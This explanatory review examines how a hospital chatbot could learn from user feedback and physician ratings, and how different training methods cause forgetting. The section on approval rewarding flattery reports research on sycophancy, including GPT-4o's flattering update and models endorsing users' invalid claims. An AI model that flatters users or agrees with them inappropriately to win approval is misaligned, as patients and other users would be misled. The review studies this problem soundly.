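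It is also unclear why LENS works. Li and colleagues do not report testing the main model with the same h for every request, or with a random h. Without such a test, h might work by giving the model information about a particular user's wishes, or simply by making it write more carefully in general.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o both wrote the satisfying answers and judged the models. If it favours its own style, that would inflate the score for SFT on those answers and its own score, which was narrowly the highest on the benchmark. LENS came out ahead despite this possible handicap. To check the judge, Li and colleagues had four people score 283 expectations with the same instructions. Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, was 0.626. If chance alone gave 30 percent agreement, that would mean about 74 percent agreement overall. The judge's scores had a correlation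 of 0.963 with the combined human scores.

Those figures support using GPT-4o as a scorer when it is given the expectation. They don't rule out a constant bias, because a judge that scored every answer one point higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with their scores. They also don't show that the extracted expectations matched what users meant, because the human scorers used the same extracted list.

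Li and colleagues proposed LENS partly because fine-tuning can disturb a model's existing behaviour, but they did not measure general performance, even for their fine-tuned models, and ExpectBench excludes coding and mathematics. An advantage of LENS is that removing its signal restores the original model exactly, as with other methods that leave the main model frozen, such as *UPSHIFT* (2026). While the signal is on, it could affect any answer, so a hospital would need to test its letters and code with LENS running.

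### Training on the conversations themselves

Jin and colleagues, at Meta, trained a model on WildChat conversations more directly. In their first method, the model reads an unsatisfactory reply and the user's follow-up, then writes a better reply. For the parent with the eight-week-old baby, the new reply would take the baby's age into account. They then use DPO to train the model on a preference pair, with the new reply as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. Their second method covers requests with no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model given a summary of the user's past preferences picks the best and worst to form a pair.

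Training with the first method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate against ChatGPT's original replies from 32.5 to 52.0 percent on held-out conversations, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the original Llama in 72.6 percent of comparisons.

Most of this improvement seems to have come from the existing quality standards of the reward models used to filter the training examples, with users' feedback adding a smaller amount. When Jin and colleagues stopped using reward models to discard poor examples, the improvement on users' held-out conversations shrank by about nine-tenths, to 2.5 points. Removing the users' follow-ups had a much smaller effect. In a control condition, the model wrote new replies without seeing the first reply or the follow-up, and training on those still raised the win rate to 46.3 percent, so the users' own words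 account for about 6 of the 19.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a general test of difficult requests, the score rose from 21.3 to 51.2 with follow-ups and to 50.0 without them.

The training data had another weakness. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text, but they kept the users' messages, so a complaint that a reply was too long could follow a short reply.

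They also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent in a separate experiment, in which simulated users pointed out mistakes that human annotators had already found in mathematical solutions. This shows that accurate criticism can improve reasoning, but real users' criticism may often be wrong.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, provide a better test of general performance. Their method compares the probability of each token in a reply before and after the model has read the user's follow-up:

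A = ln p(token | conversation, follow-up) − ln p(token | conversation)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.5 to 0.05, A is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. A follow-up on an unrelated subject leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, so it has little effect on training.

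They trained several small models on 14,000 conversations, either filtered for useful feedback or picked at random. For comparison, they trained one model to imitate the replies in the logs.

| Model and training | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Follow-ups, filtered | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
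| Follow-ups, random | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Follow-ups, filtered | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Imitating logged replies | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

Training on follow-ups mostly preserved general performance, with small losses on hard problems for the smaller model and for training on the random conversations. Training the model to imitate the logged replies seriously reduced general performance. This fits the theory that off-policy SFT moves a model further from its starting point, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo was weaker than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, so the model was partly learning to write worse answers.

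These benchmarks don't measure safe conduct, which is where Kleine Buening and colleagues see the main danger. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual replies, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions. They warn that a user could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe answers in the same way, because the method learns from both harmless feedback and manipulation without distinguishing them. This risk matters more for systems that learn continuously while in use, such as the one Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *OpenClaw-RL*. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes training an assistant to predict how a user will respond to a draft and revise it before sending. So far, this work has used simulated users to generate responses to drafts that no real user saw.

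### When approval rewards flattery

A user's approval is weak evidence about anything the user can't check. The parent can tell whether a reply was clear and kind, but a physician can better judge whether its reassurance was justified. ExpectBench gives credit for meeting an expectation regardless of whether the expectation is a good one. In one sample expectation, the user wants text that doesn't sound like ChatGPT and contains minor human-like errors "for authenticity".

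Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them inappropriately. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which became so flattering after an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that the new signal had helped weaken the one that kept flattery in check. The update included other changes, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

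*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Because the fine-tuning targeted warmth directly, the result shows what could happen if users reward warmth, not how often they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises results from ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark of advice and moral conflicts. Replies from 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human replies did. The models supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases.

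Newer work weakens the claim that people's preferences are the main cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of human comparisons to compare how often people preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the part of users, and by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two replies. It led by only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

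A worrying exception was invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live user approval, so this result is the most relevant to a hospital that plans to learn from patients' ratings. The same group also found that placing a summary of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points across 14 models. Jin and colleagues' methods use such summaries.

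Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came later, during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, when OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. Yang and colleagues make a good case that developers can't prevent sycophancy by fixing preference data alone. But they studied standard training recipes, so their results don't show what happens when a developer adds live users' approval as a reward, as OpenAI did.

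Flattery also persists in current models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on messages taken or adapted from WildChat and found unsolicited praise in 54 percent of the checks for it. Like ExpectBench, this test selects for failure, since each check covers a fault that at least one of three older models had committed on the same message. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. Across all kinds of harmful social behaviour, violation rates were 13.8 percent for Grok-4.7, 19.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had higher violation rates than Grok-4.7 even though both scored better on a general index of ability.

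*Learning through Discernment* (2026) sensibly proposes that systems that learn from users should trust a user's judgment only when the user can check the result, and should ignore unclear reactions rather than guess what they mean. A hospital that followed this rule could learn from patients whether replies were too long, too technical or in the wrong language, but it would not treat a parent's thanks as evidence that their baby didn't need to see a doctor.

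## Expert ratings: what a specialist's preference records

For medical questions whose answers patients can't judge, the hospital could ask its physicians to compare answers, then train the chatbot on the ones they choose. This assumes that physicians choose for medical reasons and that other physicians would mostly make the same choices.

### Votes and safety scores from the same clinicians

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analyses data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons, covering 13 models. They also scored answers on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy, from −2 to +2, where −1 or lower means a clinically meaningful problem. In 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, the clinician who voted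 had also scored both answers, so Elhassan and colleagues could check each vote against how safe that clinician judged the answers to be.

In 46.0 percent of these votes, the clinician had scored the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. The two answers tied in 42.0 percent of the votes, and the chosen answer scored lower in 4.0 percent.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower |
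|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Most of the 46.0 percent are ties, which are common on a five-point scale. If both answers deserve +2 for harmlessness, the clinician has to choose between them on other grounds. When clinicians scored one answer as safer, they chose it 93 percent of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). They chose the less safe answer in 4 percent of all votes, compared with the roughly 29 percent expected if their votes had been unrelated to safety.

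The 93 percent may be too favourable, because a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything. A tie can mean that both answers were safe or that both were dangerous, and Elhassan and colleagues don't report how many ties were of each kind. For electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9 percent of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, so most comparisons were probably between two bad answers. A clinician can still prefer one of them, and DPO would then train the model towards a dangerous answer because the alternative was worse. A hospital could avoid this by collecting a safety score with each vote and dropping pairs whose chosen answer fails.

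### What else wins a vote

In 19.8 percent of the votes, the chosen answer was no better than the rejected one on any safety-related criterion. DPO gives these pairs the same starting weight as any others, so the model learns whatever else the clinician liked about the answer.

To find out what that was, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the votes from differences between the two answers. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R²:

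pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the prediction / log-likelihood of a coin toss)

Pseudo-R² is 0 for predictions no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect ones. Raising 0.5 to the power of (1 − pseudo-R²) gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the predictions assigned to the clinician's actual choices.

| Information used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
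| Refusals and advice to seek care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than safety and accuracy did, but the two sets of features overlap heavily. Adding the first set to the second raises the pseudo-R² by only 0.18, and adding the second to the first raises it by 0.14. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but completeness can affect safety, as when an answer about infant fever never mentions the child's age. The results show that presentation affects votes separately from safety, but not that clinicians care more about presentation than safety.

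Length on its own may matter less than it seems. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 votes from clinicians who asked models their own questions. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But after the analysis accounted for formatting and for which model wrote each answer, bold text was still a significant predictor of preference and length was not. Clinicians gave a written reason for 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in about a fifth. Clinicians may often want detail, which takes more words. A model trained on their votes could still learn to write longer answers in general, because a difference in length can change DPO's margin whatever the clinician's reason.

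*Preferred, Not Safer* is less informative about which models are safe. Clinicians' favorite model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, yet 18.0 percent of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 6.8 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, the second-least popular model. These rates are not directly comparable because clinicians rated the models on different cases. Specialties chose models relevant to their own work, and complex cases such as electrocardiograms went more often to models that accept images. A model can therefore have a high failure rate because its cases were hard. The paper's plot gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, while the figures in its table give about −0.06. Without a common set of cases, neither correlation can show whether clinicians prefer more dangerous models.

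### How often physicians agree

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions from public preference datasets, each with two answers and a user's choice between them, and had three physicians independently choose between the same answers. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2 percent of the questions and split two to one on the rest. Since all three pairs of physicians agree in a unanimous vote and only one pair agrees in a split vote, pairs of physicians agreed on average 55.2 + 44.8/3 ≈ 70 percent of the time.

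Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With two equally popular options, chance agreement is 50 percent, so an observed agreement of 70 percent would give a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Lyu and colleagues report 0.47, which implies chance agreement of about 44 percent, perhaps because the physicians could also call a tie.

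The physicians' choices matched the original users' choices 60 to 64 percent of the time. Physicians agreed with one another 70 percent of the time, only 6 to 10 points more often. These are plain match rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the kappa of 0.47, which corrects for chance agreement. The physicians agreed with one another no more often than the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers, who agreed about 73 percent of the time, although the tasks were different.

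Physicians also disagree when they judge one answer against a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these pass-or-fail judgements from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. Physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases, so two of them agreed about 78 percent of the time. But because 77 percent of all judgements were passes, two physicians would agree 65 percent of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²), which makes kappa a little under 0.4. HealthBench's physicians agreed more often than ClinAlign's but have a lower kappa, so kappas from different tasks are hard to compare.

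Missing information accounted for some of the disagreement. If a message about fever doesn't give the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a ten-year-old. Physicians split on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4 percent where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain. A hospital could reduce disagreement by giving its raters more complete cases, but probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

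### Psychiatrists and lawyers

Agreement was much lower in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Reliability for a single rater, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. This measure would be low even when raters differed only slightly if the answers were of similar quality. The psychiatrists' scores typically lay about half a point from their average. The scores varied more for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than for those about ADHD, where a mistake would usually matter less.

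The lowest figure was for whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96 percent of those that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

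Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion could resolve such differences, because each psychiatrist was applying a coherent view of good care. A more precise rubric would help in part by listing the reminder and the suggestion of professional help as separate items. The two psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer contained each, but someone would still have to decide whether the reminder was necessary.

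Asking experts directly about safety doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians reached a kappa of only 0.43 on whether answers complied with patient safety, even after the researchers excluded low-confidence judgements. Agreement also depends on which quality experts are rating. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how soothing a reply was but 0.40 on how endorsing it was.

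Lawyers disagree to a similar extent. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law judged whether court decisions had applied particular articles of law without citing them. They agreed on 66.6 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.33. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, so they ranked the answers fairly similarly, but they typically differed by about two points per answer. Agreement was somewhat higher in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), where legal experts assessed compliance with the EU's AI Act. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.651. The paper still describes this as too low for strong conclusions.

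### Majority votes or preserved disagreement

Lyu and colleagues used the majority choice for each question, which works well if disagreement is mostly random error. If every question were equally hard and each physician independently had the same chance of picking the answer most physicians would prefer, that chance would have to be about 82 percent for three physicians to agree unanimously on 55.2 percent of questions. A majority of three would then pick the preferred answer 91 percent of the time. In practice, physicians are closely split on some questions, and on those a panel of three is not much better than chance at picking the answer most physicians would prefer.

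A majority vote also turns a two-to-one split and a unanimous vote into identical preference pairs. Developers could keep the difference by training towards the actual share of votes. With m as DPO's margin, the loss for a two-to-one split would be

loss = −(2/3) × ln σ(β × m) − (1/3) × ln σ(−β × m)

This loss is lowest when β × m = ln 2, so with β at 0.1, training would stop pushing the two answers apart at a margin of about 7. With the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Preserving the split would limit how far the model moves on contested questions, which might also limit side effects on other tasks.

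For scores, the usual approach is to average over several experts. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The psychiatrists' overall reliability is 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of all three, and would reach about 0.77 for the average of nine similar raters. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which experts rated simulated counselling sessions, found a comparable rise on four of its five measures, from 0.20–0.26 for one expert to 0.79–0.84 for averages. High reliability means that another panel of the same kind would produce a similar average, even if no expert holds the view that average represents. For example, averaging a 4 and a 2 for the AI reminder gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking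 experts to state their approach before they rate, keeping the ratings from each approach separate, and sending the most disputed kinds of case to a person.

### Pairs or rubrics

Asking experts to compare two answers removes one source of disagreement, because a strict expert and a lenient one can rank the answers the same way even if they would score them differently. But most of the disagreement remains. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, including law and nursing, compared pieces of work from their own fields. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, and the professionals still agreed only 70.8 percent of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one rater calls a tie and the other prefers one piece.

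Agreement on rubric items can be much higher. In *MKA* (2026), which tested AI agents on professional tasks, human raters agreed on 99.8 percent of pass-or-fail judgements. But the tasks were different, and HealthBench's physicians agreed only about 78 percent of the time in the same format. The wording of the criteria probably explains part of this gap, since most HealthBench criteria call for a judgement about what is appropriate. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), scoring answers point by point raised lawyers' agreement on correctness by 11 percent but barely changed their agreement on relevance.

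A rubric can also make experts look more united than they are. For ClinAlign, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question from the two answers and the physicians' majority choice. One physician suggested changes and a second checked them. They accepted 75.3 percent of the rubrics in the first round and the rest by the third. The rubrics later proved useful for training. But the physicians had split on 44.8 percent of the questions, and a rubric drafted from the majority's choice could easily leave out the dissenting physician's reasons.

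The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per question. If those hours include the three original votes, each vote or review took roughly a minute. A hospital could spend longer on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Which experts to ask

The choice of expert seems to matter much less in HealthBench than in the psychiatrists' ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in HealthBench's pass-or-fail judgements. In the psychiatrists' scores on the limits of AI, the strictest and most lenient raters were 1.69 points apart on average. But the 2.4 percent doesn't include disagreements about particular kinds of case that don't make one physician stricter overall. HealthBench's physicians also judged answers against criteria written in advance,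 while the psychiatrists partly had to decide for themselves what a good answer required.

The choice of expert therefore probably matters more for writing a standard than for applying it. Jafari and colleagues suggest that developers of a tool with a known purpose give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose. The hospital could have its own paediatricians write the criteria for fever messages, since they know which patients it sees and how quickly it can see them. A wider group of physicians could then check answers against those criteria.

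## Controlled experiments on what models forget

Once the hospital has its physicians' answers, comparisons or rubrics, it must choose how to train on them. In a controlled experiment, researchers start from one model, change one thing about the training, and measure what the model can still do. Most of these experiments use questions with checkable answers rather than expert preferences, so their results apply more directly to the choice of training method than to the physicians' judgement.

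### Imitation against reinforcement learning

For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by SFT on worked answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers kept only worked answers that reached the right result. Other copies learned from the same prompts by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested every copy on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions, pronoun resolution, instruction following and coding.

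Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. Comparing one run of each would have been unfair, because aggressive settings teach more but also do more damage. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

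The team then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so the team built a miniature version of the problem. A small network learned to recognise pictures of clothing and to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many sets of labels could be fully correct. The team then trained the network further on digits alone and tracked its accuracy on clothing. Across about 500 runs per method, a curve based on KL(base||new), measured on the digits, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the parameters explained only 34 to 58 percent, depending on how the team measured it. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent.

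In the digit task, researchers could also calculate an ideal set of labels, which were all correct and as close as possible to the network's existing predictions. A network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This supports the theory that the damage from SFT depends on which answers the model imitates. Nobody can calculate the ideal answers for a fever message, because there are too many acceptable replies. But the hospital could try to get closer to the ideal by having the chatbot draft each reply and asking physicians to change only what is wrong.

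### Wrong answers or the model's own answers

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the result. The model learns from its own answers, and training pushes it away from the wrong ones. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2025) attribute the result to the push away from wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* describes Lai's explanation slightly differently, as an effect of how the algorithm compares each answer's score with the other answers' scores.

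Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two explanations on the chemistry questions. They ran an on-policy method that ignored wrong answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. They also ran SimPO, a relative of DPO, on right and wrong answers that other models had written, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The SimPO result matters for a hospital that plans to use DPO, because DPO is usually off-policy too.

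*Retaining by Doing* includes a similar test with REINFORCE, an older algorithm. When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers have no effect on its updates. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where SFT used answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Gains are points gained on the trained task, and losses are the average points lost on other tasks, so a negative loss is an improvement.

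| Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Ignoring wrong answers made the model learn less, but in two of the three tasks it didn't make the model forget more. In the third, instruction following, REINFORCE lost more than twice as much as GRPO for almost the same gain, so training on wrong answers may give some protection against forgetting.

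The answers also have to be fairly recent. Models trained only on answers they had written before training began still forgot a lot. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and kept the correct ones, forgetting was mild or absent. A hospital could copy this without running full reinforcement learning. The chatbot would write a batch of replies, physicians or a grader would keep the acceptable ones, and the hospital would run a round of SFT on those before repeating the cycle.

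*Retaining by Doing* gives weaker support than *RL's Razor* for KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Across its models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52. That corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, which isn't strictly comparable with the 0.71 in *RL's Razor* because that figure came from a curve. The correlation is probably weak partly because it pools very different tasks. One small Llama model had a divergence of about 1,255 after SFT on arithmetic puzzles and lost 24.2 points. After SFT on general knowledge, its divergence was only 48, but it lost 28.9 points. Lower divergence could also accompany more forgetting within a single task. When the same model learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, its divergence was only 39, but it lost 34.6 points. KL divergence therefore separates reinforcement learning from SFT quite well but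 is a poor basis for choosing between two SFT runs.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B learned science questions faster through SFT but forgot more, and that SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities. It also found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting. *GFT* (2026) reports the same ranking for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with SFT producing the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting.

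The source of the example answers also affects how much a model forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is more similar to Qwen3-32B. On one hard science test, the Qwen model trained by SFT outscored the models trained by reinforcement learning. Physicians' prose probably differs more from a chatbot's own writing than a related model's answers do, so training on it may cause more forgetting than either Gemma or Qwen showed.

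### How much depends on the training settings

The main objection to these results is that the researchers may have trained their SFT models too aggressively. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran experiments from *Retaining by Doing* and changed only two settings for SFT. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of examples used to compute each change. The table gives the gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on other tasks.

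| Model and trained task | SFT, original settings | SFT, new settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared, and in the first row the model also learned more. Smaller batches help because they allow more updates. Two passes through 12,000 examples give about 190 updates with a batch size of 128 but 1,500 with a batch size of 16, so the model can still learn the task even when each update is small. *Retaining by Doing* had tried a lower learning rate for one kind of SFT and found that the model learned too little, even with more passes.

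The original settings are also in some doubt. *Retaining by Doing* lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for its larger models, but Joshi and colleagues used the rate in the released training script, which is ten times higher, and reproduced the heavy forgetting.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that SFT forgets because it is off-policy. It is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs over many settings, including the learning rate and batch size that Joshi and colleagues eventually chose for chemistry. The two sets of results still conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models with 7 and 14 billion parameters could not reach high accuracy in chemistry without losing a lot of general performance. Joshi and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's chemistry score by 34.6 points with an average loss of only 1.4. They also had trouble reproducing the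 amount of forgetting reported in a follow-up to *RL's Razor*, and they don't know why. A hospital shouldn't assume that its own losses from SFT would match any published figure.

Better settings did not help everywhere. Joshi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on US bar exam questions, with explanations written by another model. The best SFT run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. Its mathematics score fell by 19 points and its instruction-following score by 23. When they limited the average loss to 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. Of the tasks they tried, this one is the closest to professional judgement, and it is where careful SFT caused the largest loss in general performance.

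### Learning from examples through self-distillation

The follow-up is by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. It offers a way to learn from written examples while staying on-policy. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The chatbot reads a parent's message and writes a reply.
2. A second copy of the chatbot reads the same message together with a physician's reply to it. This copy is the teacher.
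3. The teacher goes through the chatbot's reply token by token and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
4. Training moves the chatbot's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss for one reply is KL(teacher||chatbot) summed over the reply's tokens. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the chatbot's as it learns. The method relies on the teacher using the physician's reply as guidance instead of copying it. In the tool-use task, the model solved 42 percent of problems alone and all of them when given the matching example. With the example, its answers were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT.

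One of the tasks used about 20,000 clinical reasoning questions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Training | Medical accuracy | Average of six general benchmarks | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| SFT | 35.5 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| Self-distillation | 40.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 |

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage, because the team chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues could not rerun the medical experiment because the data weren't available. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, SFT did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use. Self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam questions, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4. Self-distillation also caused severe forgetting at high learning rates, though over a narrower range than SFT.

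Self-distillation may be most useful for corrections that the chatbot would almost never produce by itself. In such cases GRPO finds few correct answers to reward, but a teacher model shown the right answer can still guide the chatbot towards it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have known about. After self-distillation it answered 89 percent of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 percent after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 98 and 80 percent. A hospital whose guidance has changed since pre-training faces a similar problem. But the team reported general benchmark scores only for the other tasks, so the effect of adding these facts on general performance is unknown.

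They also tested a model that reasons at length before it answers, as most leading models now do. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical answers that didn't include any reasoning. SFT lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent and shortened its responses by 29 percent. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7 percent and kept most of the length. Physicians normally write replies without explaining every step of their reasoning, so SFT on those replies could make a reasoning model worse at medicine itself.

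Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT in these experiments. It did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion parameters, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Models trained this way sometimes began their responses with phrases like "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. The method also worked poorly for large changes in how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason aloud.

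*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on programming problems, and that SFT on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting than on-policy self-distillation. The GRPO result is consistent with the proof in *Denser ≠ Better* that self-distillation generally moves a model further than it needs to, because the proof compares self-distillation with the smallest possible change, which real GRPO runs don't always achieve.

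### What small models and a few benchmarks miss

Nearly all the language models in these experiments have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families from 2024. Size seems to matter little within that range. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off for SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Joshi and colleagues repeated their main findings at 14 billion. But the hospital's chatbot might be far larger, and it has probably had much more preference training and reinforcement learning. It would have more learned behaviour to lose, but it might also need smaller changes to meet the physicians' standards. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

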